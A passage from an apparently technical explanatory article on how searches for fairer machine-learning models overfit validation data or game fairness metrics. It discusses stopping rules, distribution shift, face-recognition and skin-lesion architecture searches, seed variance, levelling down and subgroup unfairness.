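| German Credit, random forest | random seed | +0.0015 | −0.0032 | 0.4% |
| German Credit, random forest | training rows | −0.0061 | +0.0034 | 1.3% |

An asterisk means the change went in the same direction in at least 95 per cent of the repeated searches. On Adult, every search reduced the gap on people whose data it had not used. The random forests also became more useful, so the firm would have given up nothing. On German Credit, no reduction was significant.

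The asterisks don't account for which people happened to be in the evaluation and test sets, because the repeated searches drew different models but used the same sets every time. The decision tree's reduction of 0.0453 is too large for that to matter much. The random forest's reduction of 0.0058 is smaller than the standard error of a single gap on a test set of this size, although comparing similar models on the same people is less noisy than measuring one model. The table also omits the reductions measured on the evaluation data. It shows that choosing by validation fairness helped on Adult, but a firm that reported its evaluation score might still have overstated the improvement.

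The last column reports what Laufer and colleagues call "passing over" a fairer model. With 100 candidates, a random pick would have the smallest test gap 1 per cent of the time. On German Credit, the searches did about as well as random picks. On Adult they did far better, but between 27 and 70 per cent of them still rejected a model that turned out fairer on the test data, and this share rose with the number of candidates. Some legal scholars have proposed punishing firms that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues conclude that this may be a mistake, because firms searching in good faith will often reject such models.

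The conclusion is sound, but the percentages overstate the harm. The test set is also a sample, so a rejected model may have done better on it only by chance. The difference may also be trivial, especially among random forests, whose gaps vary little between seeds.

### When to stop retraining

A firm can always train one more model, so it needs a way to decide when it has done enough. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) weigh the cost of training another model against the expected reduction in the gap. That reduction is the probability that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement when it does.

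The firm knows neither number, so Hays and colleagues put an upper bound on both. The improvement can't exceed the best gap so far, u, because they do not count a gap below zero as an improvement. For the probability of a better model after t models, they prove the bound

p_t = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

which holds at every step of the search at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The search stops when u · p_t falls below γ, the cost of training a model divided by the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one unit.

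Suppose the lender's best model so far has a gap of 0.08, and δ is 0.05.

| Models trained | Bound on the probability of a better one | Bound on the expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 0.111 | 0.0089 |
| 501 | 0.018 | 0.0015 |
| 1,001 | 0.010 | 0.0008 |

If the lender thinks a reduction of less than 0.001 is not worth another model, it can stop after about 770 models, assuming the best gap stays at 0.08. The bound is cautious. It puts the chance that a 62nd model will beat the first 61 at no more than 11 per cent, but before anyone has seen the scores, that chance is one in 62, or 1.6 per cent. This caution allows the lender to look at the results after every model and stop at any point, without fixing the number of models or the value of γ in advance.

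To test the rule, Hays and colleagues needed to know each model's true gap, so they treated a complete dataset as the whole population and drew 3,000 rows from it for the firm to use. They trained 5,000 models for each combination of dataset and learning algorithm and repeated this with 45 different draws, for a total of about four million models in the final version. The datasets were Adult, employment records from Alabama and mortgage records from New York, and the groups were White and non-White people. Training the models cost an estimated $165.

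In every combination, the expected reduction per new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. In several, it was extremely small after fewer than ten. The rule usually let the search run tens of models longer than it would have with full information, and longer still with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

The early flattening fits the formula for the winner's curse. The expected maximum of 61 draws from a standard normal is about 0.007 higher than that of 60. If the models' true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.013, which is typical of these experiments, adding a 61st model lowers the smallest true gap by about 0.0001 on average. When the search selects on noisy measurements, the selected model's true gap falls by less.

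The stopping rule bounds the benefit of further retraining, but not the gap of the chosen model. The lender in the opening example could correctly stop searching with a pipeline whose gap was 0.03 on the validation set and 0.12 on new applicants.

Even the bound on further gains is less reliable when the firm has only measured gaps. Using the true gaps, Hays and colleagues found fewer than ten violations among 225,000 simulated searches for each combination. With measured gaps, at most 5 per cent of searches should have broken the bound at any point.

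| Share of searches that broke the bound | Adult | Alabama employment | New York mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Random forest | 7.7% | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.6% | 19.6% | 0.0% |

When Fairlearn's fairness constraints were part of training, the rate on the Alabama data rose to between 40 and 48 per cent.

Hays and colleagues blame their artificial test set-up. Their guarantee for measured gaps assumes that the winner's curse, the amount by which the best measured gap understates the true one, does not shrink on average as the search continues. They think this usually holds in practice but fails in their simulations, where a limited pool of models makes the pattern uneven. However, the paper's inequality for this assumption is the reverse of what its proof needs, and the check on the assumption uses the same reversed sign,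 so the explanation needs rechecking.

The reason may be simpler. The bound on the expected reduction is proportional to the best measured gap. If a lucky sample makes that gap look almost zero, the rule indicates that there is nothing left to gain, even though the true gap is larger. This would happen most often where gaps are small, and the results mostly follow that pattern. The average true gap was between 0.19 and 0.30 on the mortgage data, where the bound held, and between 0.03 and 0.07 on the Alabama data, where it failed most. If this is right, the rule is least reliable for a lender whose models are already close to a strict fairness limit.

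The rule also requires the firm to fix its training procedure in advance. That procedure may draw settings at random, so the theory covers random search over pipelines, but not adaptive searches such as FairBO. Hays and colleagues leave adaptive searches to future work, which they expect to need new mathematical tools.

### Why Adult and German Credit give different answers

How much of a search's reduction carries over to new people depends on how much the models truly differ, compared with the measurement error. Suppose the models' true gaps have a standard deviation of s, and the part of the measurement error that differs from model to model has a standard deviation of e. If both are normal, choosing the best of N models gives

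measured reduction = m_N · √(s² + e²)

real reduction = m_N · s² / √(s² + e²)

where m_N is again the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal. The share of the measured reduction that is real is s²/(s² + e²).

Hays and colleagues measured each model on the whole population, so their experiments give realistic values for s. In eight of their nine combinations of dataset and ordinary algorithm, s was between 0.010 and 0.021. The next table uses s = 0.013 and N = 100. The measurement error is based on the earlier standard errors for a 30 per cent validation set and a correlation of 0.8 between models.

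| | Dataset the size of Adult | Dataset the size of German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one gap | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| Part that differs between models (e) | 0.0036 | 0.026 |
| Measured reduction | 0.034 | 0.073 |
| Real reduction | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| Share that is real | 93% | 20% |

The search on the small dataset appears to reduce the gap by more than twice as much as the search on the larger dataset, but its real reduction is half as large. This calculation is simplified. Models trained on fewer people probably differ more from one another, which would make more of the reduction real. The calculation still explains how Laufer and colleagues could find lasting reductions on Adult and none they could confirm on German Credit.

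Under these assumptions, a longer search doesn't make the chosen model less fair on average. Both reductions grow slowly with N, and so does the difference between them. A lender that searches longer therefore gets a slightly fairer model, but the model's score is more misleading.

The type of model matters because it affects s. Resampling the training rows changes a single decision tree a lot and a random forest much less, because a forest averages many trees. Accordingly, decision trees had the largest reduction on Adult, and their searches most often found the model that was fairest on the test data.

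A search also needs a gap to reduce. Laufer and colleagues attribute their result on German Credit partly to its "minuscule" initial disparity, which seems to contradict the average disparities of 8 or 9 per cent that Black and colleagues found on the same dataset. The two groups used different features and training methods, but much of the difference may again be noise from the small test sets. When the true gap is close to zero, the formulas above predict a reduction that no search could achieve.

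Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) provide more evidence on data size in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*. They limited how much of a model's explained variation could come from race, sex and age, then repeatedly resampled the data, retrained the model and measured that share on people left out of training. The results centred close to the limit, with some above it. A lender should expect this from any method that aims exactly at a limit and leaves no margin.

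With records of 20,800 law students, the uncertainty was small enough to tell apart models trained under neighbouring limits. With the 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data, the uncertainty ranges overlapped even for models trained under limits of 0.2 and 0.5, so a firm could tighten its limit from 0.5 to 0.2 and be unable to show that the model had changed. Sample size is probably not the only reason for the difference, because the two analyses also used different kinds of regression and different measures of unfairness.

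### New people from a different population

In all the experiments so far, the new people came from the same population as the old ones. In practice, lenders move into new regions, and applicants change over time. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the people in the data and those the model later makes decisions about. Black and colleagues tested its effect on the same four types of model, again training them to reduce the gap between women and men. They trained and tested mortgage models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. They also trained models to predict high incomes in California and applied them in Tennessee.

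| Selection-rate gap, per cent | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.81 | 12.07 | 7.83 | 10.22 |
| Logistic regression | 8.69 | 30.63 | 3.52 | 9.66 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 5.94 | 8.81 | 12.74 |
| Support vector machine | 1.12 | 2.68 | 3.26 | 11.48 |

All eight gaps grew. The support vector machine was the fairest of the four models in California but only the third fairest in Tennessee. Logistic regression's accuracy on the mortgage data rose from 82 to 92 per cent in the new area while its gap more than tripled, so a lender monitoring only accuracy would have missed the larger gap.

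The largest increases in Tennessee are too big to be chance, though some of the smaller increases could be. The test there used about 3,400 people, and if half were women, the standard error of a gap would be less than 0.02. The gaps for logistic regression and the support vector machine grew by 0.06 and 0.08.

This failure is separate from statistical overfitting. A larger validation set from California would have measured the California gap more precisely, but it would not have revealed the problem in Tennessee. Fairness methods don't reliably prevent this failure either. As Black and colleagues report, Giguere and colleagues found that common packages such as Fairlearn, and even some methods designed with distribution shift in mind, mostly failed to preserve, after a shift, the fairness they achieved in training.

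The direction of the change is also hard to predict. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding and colleagues built prediction tasks from US census data covering different states and years. They found that a model trained in one state could be more or less fair in another, and that the effect of the same fairness method varied greatly between states. A lender therefore needs data on people from Tennessee to measure its gap there.

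## Architecture search for fairer neural networks

Hays and colleagues could train millions of small tabular models, but neural networks that recognise faces or diagnose skin conditions take far more computation to train. Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2022) report in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* that their study of face recognition used 88,493 hours of computation on graphics cards, or about ten years on a single card.

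An architecture search therefore trains fewer candidates, and it often estimates how each would perform after full training, using a short training run or a prediction based on networks already trained. With fewer candidates, the search is less likely to pick one that scored well by luck, but these estimates add errors of their own. Chance during training also adds error, because a random seed usually determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The same architecture can turn out fairer with one seed than with another.

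Adding fairness to the score can also slow the search. *The Larger The Fairer?* (2022), an earlier paper on architecture search for skin diagnosis, explains that including fairness lowers the scores of accurate but unfair networks, which makes candidates harder to tell apart.

### A search over 729 face-recognition networks

Dooley and colleagues studied face identification, in which a network converts each photo into a list of numbers and the system looks for the photo with the closest numbers. If that photo shows someone else, it counts as an error. The *rank* of a photo is the number of photos of other people that come closer than one of the right person, so a correct match has a rank of zero. The main fairness measure is

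rank disparity = |average rank of men's photos − average rank of women's photos|

A rank disparity of 2 means that, on average, two more wrong faces come before the right one for one gender than for the other. A few very bad matches can dominate the average. Among 1,000 photos of women, a single photo with a rank of 2,000 would raise the women's average by 2.

The team first trained 29 existing architectures with various settings, in 355 total runs, on two celebrity photo datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2. Among the more accurate networks, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so picking the most accurate network would not reliably give a fair one. The team built the search around the Dual Path Network (DPN) because it had the lowest error on both datasets and one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

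A DPN repeats a block of three operations. The search chose each operation from nine kinds of convolution (a filter that scans the image), so there were 9³ = 729 possible architectures. It also chose the loss function, the optimiser and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The search software, SMAC3, treated the architecture choices as additional hyperparameters. It trained configurations for 25 epochs, or full passes through the training data, and continued the more promising ones for up to 100.

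Dooley and colleagues ran one search per dataset, using only the training and validation data, and chose three finalists for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. They then retrained each finalist with three seeds and measured it on the test data as well.

On CelebA, the finalists had test errors of 3 to 4 per cent and beat every existing architecture with an error below 10 per cent on both error and rank disparity. On the validation data, they had also beaten all the less accurate networks worth considering, but on the test data one DPN with an error of 13 per cent had a smaller disparity. On VGGFace2, the finalist had an error of 3.66 per cent and a rank disparity of 0.23. In one of the paper's tables, the best DPN has an error of 3.56 per cent and a disparity of 0.27, which would make the finalist fairer but slightly less accurate. In another, that DPN has an error of 3.98 per cent, which would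 make the finalist better on both.

Dooley and colleagues attribute much of the bias to architecture, but their search also tuned the learning rate, while the existing architectures were given only a few preset rates. Two of the configurations the search found use rates of about 0.28 and 0.32, whereas the comparison's standard rate for the same optimiser was 0.1. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that the optimiser and learning rate clearly affect fairness in image models, while network depth matters less. They also found that many bias-reduction methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. Dooley and colleagues would need to tune the existing architectures just as thoroughly to show how much of their improvement comes from the new ones.

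The paper's most striking result, a drop in one finalist's rank disparity on CelebA from 2.18 to 0.03, is probably luck. It came from combining the finalist with a method that randomly changes some training labels, and the same method raised the disparity of the other two finalists from 2.27 to 5.46 and from 1.96 to 4.50. The 0.03 figure is also the smallest of 16 results for CelebA, and an absolute difference can come close to zero just because the disadvantage is switching from one gender to the other.

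### Tests on other faces and other groups

Dooley and colleagues then tested their trained networks on six other photo collections, and the networks found by search were more accurate than the existing ones on all six. On LFW, for example, the VGGFace2 finalist was 96.6 per cent accurate, compared with 93.0 per cent for the best existing network.

They also measured fairness for attributes that the search had not used. For age, they divided the faces in AgeDB into four groups.

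| Network | Training data | Accuracy on AgeDB, per cent | Largest gap between age groups, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXNet | VGGFace2 | 59.2 | 28.9 |
| DPN, AdamW optimiser | VGGFace2 | 61.3 | 21.1 |
| DPN, SGD optimiser | VGGFace2 | 71.9 | 22.5 |
| Searched network | VGGFace2 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| DPN, CosFace loss | CelebA | 65.6 | 27.2 |
| DPN, MagFace loss | CelebA | 68.2 | 31.3 |
| Searched network 1 | CelebA | 80.2 | 19.6 |
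| Searched network 2 | CelebA | 80.4 | 26.5 |
| Searched network 3 | CelebA | 79.9 | 20.1 |

All four searched networks were more accurate and had smaller age gaps than the existing networks trained on the same data, although a gap of 19 points is still large. The results for race were more mixed. Five fairness measures and two training datasets gave ten comparisons. The searched networks were better on both accuracy and fairness in five. In the other five, they offered one of the best trade-offs, but at least one existing network was competitive. The main text nevertheless says that the searched networks always did better.

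These tests are good evidence that the search found better face-recognition networks, but weaker evidence that it found fairer ones, because smaller gaps may simply come with higher accuracy. The search tried to reduce the gap between men and women, but none of the tests measures that gap on new photo collections. An analysis of the networks' internal features offers some support for a real effect on how the networks treat gender. A simple classifier could infer gender from the last layer of the VGGFace2 finalist with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 86 to 91 per cent for three DPNs.

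One search per dataset also reveals little about how repeatable the result is. When Dooley and colleagues tried two other search algorithms, they got different architectures, with rank disparities of 0.41 and 0.60 instead of 0.23. No one seems to have published an independent replication of their work.

### BiaslessNAS and 39 images of dark skin

BiaslessNAS, which Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset*, searches for networks that classify five skin diseases about equally well on light and dark skin. A controller, itself a small neural network, proposes an architecture and the share of each training batch that comes from each group. After training the proposed network, the software calculates a reward:

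R = α · A − β · U if A is at least the required accuracy, and R = −1 otherwise

Here A is overall accuracy and U is an unfairness score, the sum of the differences between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. With two groups, U equals the gap between their accuracies. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to propose high-reward choices more often. The fairness version uses α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, and the accuracy version reverses these weights.

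| Network | Accuracy on light skin, per cent | Accuracy on dark skin, per cent | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.90 | 59.26 | 0.2264 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.95 | 67.18 | 0.1577 |
| BiaslessNAS, accuracy version | 84.37 | 69.23 | 0.1514 |
| BiaslessNAS, fairness version | 79.58 | 71.79 | 0.0779 |

Sheng and colleagues highlight that the fairness version's unfairness score is 66 per cent lower than MobileNetV2's. But the reward and the reported scores are calculated on the same validation data, as in the FairBO experiments. The paper describes no separate test set, and each row of results averages the five models with the highest reward.

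The dark-skin group also appears to be tiny. The overall accuracies imply that about 0.9 per cent of the validation images show dark skin, and nearly all the dark-skin averages fit a group of 39 images. For example, ResNet-34's 67.18 per cent equals 131 correct answers out of 195 (five models tested on 39 images each). If that count is right, the fairness version classified an average of 28 of the 39 images correctly, compared with 26.2 for ResNet-34. The standard error of one model's accuracy on 39 images is about seven percentage points.

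Suppose a search picked the best of 100 equally good networks by their accuracy on those images. If the networks' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the winner's curse formula gives an average overestimate of about eight points for the chosen network's accuracy. The fairness version's lead over ResNet-34 on dark skin is smaller, at 4.6 points. Most of the remaining improvement in its unfairness score comes from lower accuracy on light skin.

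### Newer searches and their test data

In *MoENAS*, Mecharbat, Marchisio and colleagues (2025) searched for small networks that detect whether an image contains a person. Each network has nine layers, with one to eight interchangeable parts per layer, which allows about 134 million architectures. They trained 127 of these for a little over two hours each, then fitted models that predict accuracy and fairness from the number of parts in each layer. The search used these predictions to choose new architectures.

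They trained and validated the networks on one image collection, COCO, and tested them on another, FACET, which labels ten levels of skin tone. But the search objectives included accuracy and skin-tone fairness on FACET, so the test set served as a second validation set. The main result may therefore be too favourable. It is a gap of 5.6 points between the lightest and darkest skin, compared with 14.1 for existing networks. The paper's results table gives different figures, with a gap of 5.0 points for the networks found by the search and an average of just under 10 for existing ones.

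The search also tried to minimise the difference between COCO and FACET accuracy. Mecharbat and colleagues present the resulting difference of 0.21 points as a sign of low overfitting, but it is not independent evidence because the search selected for a small difference.

In *FairCompressAgent*, Guo and Shi (2026) used software to search over 40 ways of compressing an existing skin-diagnosis network, a task closely related to architecture search. They chose models on validation data and used test data only afterwards, to measure differences in true-positive rates between light and dark skin.

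| True-positive-rate disparity | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.2251 | 0.2650 |
| Most compressed selected model | 0.2168 | 0.2562 |
| Another selected model | 0.2186 | 0.2641 |

The most compressed model kept its small advantage over the original, while the other lost most of its own. All three disparities were larger on the test data than on the validation data, so with a fixed limit of 0.23, every model would have passed on validation and none on test.

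### Training the same network again

Two training runs can produce networks that differ in fairness even when they use the same seed. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained each of 27 image-classification setups 16 times with the same data, settings, software, hardware and seed. The runs still differed slightly because graphics cards perform calculations in parallel and round the results. In one setup, these differences made the gap in favourable predictions range from 27.3 to 39.9 per cent.

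In another setup, two identical runs scored 17.9 and 20.4 per cent on a normalised measure of disparate impact, on opposite sides of a 20 per cent limit. A single run could also make a harmful method look helpful. One technique for reducing bias had a bias score of 6.1 per cent in one run, compared with 7.8 per cent for an ordinary model, but over 16 runs it averaged 8.7 per cent and the ordinary model averaged 7.4 per cent.

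Changing the seed adds further variation. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict high incomes. Its overall performance hardly changed, but the average of the gaps between women and men in true-positive and false-positive rates varied widely. The order of the training examples caused most of this variation, and the starting weights caused little. The gaps varied because some groups were scarce in the data. High-earning women were the smallest group, and the network changed its predictions for them most often as training continued.

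Fairness also varied as much between epochs of a single run as between separate runs. Software that saves the checkpoint from the fairest epoch is therefore choosing among dozens of candidates, even if it trains only one network. A short training run, like the 25-epoch runs in the face-recognition search, gives only one reading of a score that may change by the next epoch.

In a newer experiment, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*) compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, the level of audio compression, when fine-tuning a speech-recognition model. After training on 460 hours of speech, the seed explained 85 per cent of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8 per cent. For the gaps by gender and age, compression explained about 90 per cent. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed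 had much less influence, but still some.

An ordinary validation score would not have revealed the problem. Across six seeds, the share of words the model got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on audiobook recordings like those in its training data, but by 8.57 points on recordings from a wider range of speakers. This variation reflected real differences in fairness between the models, not just noise from a small test set. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech almost fourfold, the sampling uncertainty shrank by a factor of nine, but the variation between seeds barely changed.

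A search that trains each architecture once can't tell whether a network is fair because of its architecture or its random seed. Suppose it tries 100 architectures that each have an average gap of 0.10 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The fairest trained network will have a gap of about 0.05. If a company uses that exact network, the gap should stay near 0.05 for new people from the same population, assuming the search measured it accurately. This is how the seed-based searches on the Adult data could find models that were truly fairer. But if the company retrains the same architecture with a new seed, the expected gap goes back to 0.10.

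Retraining finalists with new seeds, as Dooley and colleagues did, removes the advantage of a lucky first run, but three seeds still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the gaps from three runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their average extends 0.05 in each direction. Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating the variation by measuring fairness at many epochs of one run, which takes less compute. This worked for their small networks, but they did not test it on networks as large as those used for face recognition.

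## Models that meet the metric and miss its purpose

Larger test sets and repeated training runs help show whether a small fairness gap is real, but they don't help against metric gaming, in which the gap really is small and the goal behind the check is still not met. Such a pipeline can arise in several ways, and for most of them there is evidence that fairness-constrained training or search produces it without anyone intending it.

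### The same answer for everyone

A model that refuses every applicant or approves every applicant passes all the gap-based checks, because its rates are the same in both groups (zero if it refuses everyone, one if it approves everyone).

A model that makes the same prediction for everyone loses more accuracy on some datasets than on others. Half of the 200 applicants in the opening example would default, so refusing everyone is 50 per cent accurate. On the Adult census data, predicting a low income for everyone is 76.3 per cent accurate. Where one application in a hundred is fraudulent, clearing all of them is 99 per cent accurate.

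A search can reach such models through regularisation. Perrone and colleagues note that an extreme penalty makes a linear model constant, and many search spaces include the strength of this penalty. In one of their runs on Adult, with a fairness limit of 0.05, random search found no passing model more accurate than the constant one, while FairBO found better models in the same number of trials. In their comparison of fair training methods, the best model from adversarial debiasing on Adult was probably constant, since its error of 0.237 is exactly what a constant prediction gives. Equal accuracy doesn't prove this, but a lender should check for a constant model before accepting the search's winner as fair.

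Mixing a real model with a constant one also shrinks the selection-rate gap. If the lender replaced a random 72 per cent of its pipeline's decisions with refusals, the gap would drop from 0.18 to 0.05, and accuracy from 77 to about 58 per cent. A method called Fairea uses such random replacement as a baseline that any serious fairness method should beat. Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, applied it to six existing methods. In 28 per cent of cases the methods offered a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than random replacement, and in another 11 per cent they made both worse. Their own automated search, Fair-AutoML, repaired 60 of 64 unfair cases, compared with at most 44 for the existing methods. A search that is checked against this baseline can therefore do much better than random replacement.

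### Taking from one group without giving to the other

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, examine *levelling down*, which closes a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. They imagine software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients as high risk, until the false alarms become unacceptable. They can close any remaining gap only by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patient.

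Optimising for accuracy pushes a search in this direction. Suppose the lender wants to remove its selection-rate gap of 0.18, and its model correctly estimates each person's chance of repaying. The approved applicants in group A nearest the cut-off have chances of 51, 52, 53 per cent and so on, and the nearest refused applicants in group B have chances of 49, 48, 47 per cent and so on. Reversing the first few decisions lowers accuracy very little, but each further reversal lowers it more. The table shows the expected results, rounded to whole people.

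| Change to the pipeline | Approved in A | Approved in B | Selection-rate gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 42 | 0.18 | 77% |
| Refuse 18 more in A | 42 | 42 | 0 | 75% |
| Approve 18 more in B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 75% |
| Refuse 9 more in A and approve 9 more in B | 51 | 51 | 0 | 76% |
| Approve 9 more in B | 60 | 51 | 0.09 | 76.5% |

Among the pipelines with no gap, the most accurate one approves nine more people in group B and refuses nine more in group A. Approving the nine in group B without the refusals in group A would be more accurate and give group B the same 51 loans, but a gap limit of 0.05 rules it out. The nine extra refusals serve only to meet the limit, unless the lender has a fixed sum to lend and needs the money for group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a classifier usually has no information about such a budget.

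Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that splitting the changes this way is optimal when the model's probabilities are correct. In a footnote, Mittelstadt and colleagues consider a data scientist who tries many design choices and keeps the most accurate model whose disparity is below a threshold. They expect this procedure to level down as well, and FairBO essentially automates it.

They also ran the introductory example from Fairlearn's documentation on the Adult dataset, using deeper decision trees so that the models could treat the groups differently. Whether they equalised selection rates, true-positive rates or true-negative rates, one group's rate rose and the other's fell. A standard fairness report would not show this, because it gives the gap between the groups but not each group's rate.

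The results were worse in image recognition. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The existing methods lowered accuracy for both men and women, and the accuracy gap shrank because the group with higher accuracy lost more. The paper attributes this to large networks fitting their training images almost perfectly. The gap on those images is then already close to zero, so a fairness constraint applied during training can't correct the errors on new images.

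A pipeline search scores its candidates on held-out data, so this explanation applies less to it. But a search that scores by the gap can still reject a better model. With 10,000 training images, Zietlow and colleagues' own method, which adds synthetic photos, raised accuracy from 85.68 to 85.93 per cent for the worst-served group and from 89.41 to 89.57 per cent overall, but it also widened the equal-opportunity gap from 23.18 to 25.00 points. The accuracy gains are small, but a search for the smallest gap would have chosen the model without them.

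Levelling down has also occurred in a commercial system under a legal limit. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to adjust advertisers' bids automatically so that the audiences of housing ads would be closer, by gender and estimated race, to the pool of eligible users. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with and without the adjustment. In the race tests, all 18 unadjusted ads were more than 10 per cent off target, and all 18 adjusted ads were within 10 per cent. But the adjusted ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02 per cent more. In four of the six pairs for a hair product ad, both groups saw the adjusted version less.

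Imana and colleagues had to estimate Meta's target from the adjusted ads themselves, so those ads may be further from it than they appear. The loss of reach doesn't depend on that estimate. They also found that Meta could comply with the settlement by showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. This would count as perfectly equal because the settlement's measure is based on how often an ad appears.

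### Fair by sex and by race, unfair to Black women

Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of race and sex, and approves these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Approval rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| White applicants | 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Approval rate by sex | 50% | 50% | |

Separate checks for race and sex both show a gap of zero, although Black women's chances are less than half those of Black men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The paper gives a more extreme example, in which a model approves all Black men and white women and nobody else.

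A model can meet a fairness metric and miss its purpose without anyone designing it to. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) examined four real datasets and found that models trained to maximise accuracy, with fairness limits only on single attributes, were substantially unfair to subgroups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites similar findings for several common fairness methods. A pipeline search with separate limits for race and sex would have the same weakness.

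Kearns and colleagues' remedy is a training method in which a learner fits an accurate model, an auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst fairness violation, and the learner adjusts the model. On a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, the method approximately equalised false-positive rates across a very large family of subgroups and still produced useful models. The 2018 study found large fairness gains with a mild loss of accuracy.

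The remedy has limits. Finding the subgroup with the largest violation is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning algorithms often work in practice. An imperfect model also can't treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because the people it got wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the family of subgroups and weight each violation by the subgroup's size, so a gap of 0.5 for 1 per cent of the population counts as only 0.005. Their method also returns a random mixture of models, so the same applicant could get different answers on different occasions.

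Small datasets also make subgroups hard to check. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 combinations, so a validation set of 300 people would leave almost all of them empty. Checking more subgroups closes this loophole but makes statistical overfitting more likely.

### Limits that conflict

In the opening example, 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would repay. Suppose a pipeline satisfies equalised odds exactly, with a true-positive rate of t and a false-positive rate of f in both groups. Its selection-rate gap is then

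(0.6t + 0.4f) − (0.4t + 0.6f) = 0.2(t − f)

Both gaps are zero only if t equals f, meaning the pipeline approves future defaulters at the same rate as people who will repay. So if a search requires both gaps to be zero, only models that have learned nothing about repayment can pass.

Limits above zero allow higher accuracy. If both gaps may be as large as 0.05, the best possible accuracy is 74.5 per cent, however good the data. The pipeline that achieves this has true-positive and false-positive rates of 0.75 and 0.25 in group A, and 0.80 and 0.30 in group B, so it reaches the limit on every measure. A perfect predictor would fail because its selection-rate gap would be 0.20.

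Perrone and colleagues tuned random forests on the Adult dataset to keep the gaps in selection, true-positive and false-positive rates within 0.05 all at once, and lost relatively little accuracy. But a model that makes the same prediction for everyone is 76.3 per cent accurate on Adult, so accuracy alone doesn't show how useful the passing models were.

The choice of fairness goal can also change who gets a scarce resource. Suppose the lender can make 50 loans and knows who will repay. Equal opportunity would give 30 loans to group A and 20 to group B, so that half of the creditworthy people in each group get one. Max-min fairness, which does the most for the worst-off group, would give each group 25. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that, when repayment rates differ, the group with the higher rate always gets more under equal opportunity than under max-min fairness.

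In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) tuned three types of model on five datasets to see how often searches run into such conflicts. They searched for good trade-offs between predictive performance and one fairness measure, then checked the results against another. The conflicts depended strongly on the dataset. On law school admissions, the three group measures did not conflict with one another, but all three conflicted with a measure of individual fairness, which should penalise treating similar people differently. The formula printed in the paper instead penalises treating people with different outcomes differently. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the conflicts with that measure are weak evidence about individual fairness.

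In Robertson and colleagues' law school example, one model accepted 8 per cent of Black applicants, with a selection-rate gap of 23 points, and another accepted 13 per cent, with a gap of 18 points. They report that the second accepted 2 per cent more unqualified Black applicants. But the data label only 1 per cent of Black applicants as qualified, so at least four of the five additional percentage points must be applicants labelled unqualified. If the labels are right and those students then struggled, their results could be used as evidence against later Black applicants, which is the danger in the careless hiring example from Fairlearn's documentation.

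### Labels that contain the bias

Suppose 60 people in each group would repay, but the lender's records come from loan officers who wrongly marked 20 of the 60 in group B as bad risks. A pipeline that reproduces the records perfectly approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. Measured against these records, it is 100 per cent accurate and has an equalised-odds gap of zero. But it approves everyone in group A who would repay and only two thirds of those in group B, a true-positive gap of 0.33.

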